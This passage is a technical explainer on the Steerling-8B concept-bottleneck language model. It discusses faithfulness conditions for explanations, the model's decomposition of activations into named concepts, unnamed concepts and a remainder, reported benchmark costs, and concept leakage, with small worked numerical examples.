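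They call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* requires it to predict how the output will change when someone intervenes on the model:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the largest error allowed. *Validity* requires that training has prepared the model for the intervention. Covering a photograph with grey dots fails the second condition if the network has never seen such dots.

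Both conditions refer to a stated set of interventions, and an explanation can meet them for one set but not another. In the four-input model that Shanklin and colleagues constructed, the scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match how much the output falls when each input is removed alone. The scores for inputs 3 and 4 add up to 3, but removing both inputs lowers the output by 19.

Steerling-8B meets the validity condition for deleted words through its training task, which is to fill in masked words. A mask is something it has seen constantly, so masking a word is a fair way to ask what happens without it. For concepts, Madsen and colleagues place an extra module between the last hidden layer and the output. It splits the layer's activations h into three parts:

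h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is the sum of the directions of over 33,000 named concepts, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. These concepts come from automatic labels on the training text. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns during training, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each word's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts, so we can calculate in advance how changing a concept's strength at this point will affect the logits.

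The sum is exact because ε is defined as the remainder. A sparse autoencoder plus its error would also add up exactly for an ordinary model. This model differs in its training, which makes it learn its concepts and its task together and discourages it from relying on ε.

### What Guide Labs reports about the cost

According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of openly available models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. No outside group produced these figures. The other models also differ in training data and design, so the gap can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

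They made a better-controlled comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the module imposes a small, fixed penalty that doesn't grow with scale. The module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models suffer most. But the conclusion rests on curves fitted to small models, and some of the estimates are very uncertain. For the design that Steerling-8B uses, the fitted limit on the loss is 1.94, with a 90% interval from about 0.14 to 2.47.

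They also report that 87.6% of the size of the contributions to Steerling-8B's logits comes from concepts rather than from ε. This figure includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's output people can put into words. For example, if named concepts contribute 0.5 to a logit, unnamed ones 3, and ε 0.5, the concept share is 87.5%, but named concepts contribute only an eighth of the total.

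### A fragile feature under a sensible name

The model computes the exact sum only after an ordinary deep network has estimated how strongly each concept is present. That network learns from labels, as an image classifier does, and ordinary training lets it use any feature that predicts them. The argument of Ilyas and colleagues therefore applies to each concept.

In the two-input example, suppose a model has one concept, named after the visible input x₁, and computes its strength as x₁ + 40x₂. The final logit is twice this strength. For a typical input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, the strength is 5 and the logit is 10, and the explanation attributes all 10 points to the visible feature. This explanation perfectly predicts the effect of changing the concept's strength. Yet 8 of the 10 points come from the faint pattern, x₂, and an adversary who shifts both inputs by 0.2 can turn the concept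 negative.

Madsen and colleagues recognise this problem, which they call concept leakage, and give the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation's number is then correct, but its description is incomplete. They treat an accurate description as a separate condition for an interpretable model, and say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

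The safeguards make leakage less likely but don't rule it out. During part of training, the module uses the correct concept labels instead of its own estimates, so the output layer can't always rely on extra information hidden in those estimates. A separate penalty discourages overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, but it doesn't test for a second pattern inside a named one. A language model also rated how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept makes more likely, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. That rating measures a concept's effect on the output, so it wouldn't reveal a fragile pattern in the input that helps activate the concept.

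A researcher could look for fragile patterns by attacking the concepts instead of the final answer. This means searching for the smallest change to an input that turns a concept on or off, then asking whether people would still apply the concept's name to the changed input. Adversarially training the part of the model that detects concepts might then remove these patterns, though it would probably reduce accuracy further. The four losses used to train Steerling-8B don't include an adversarial term.
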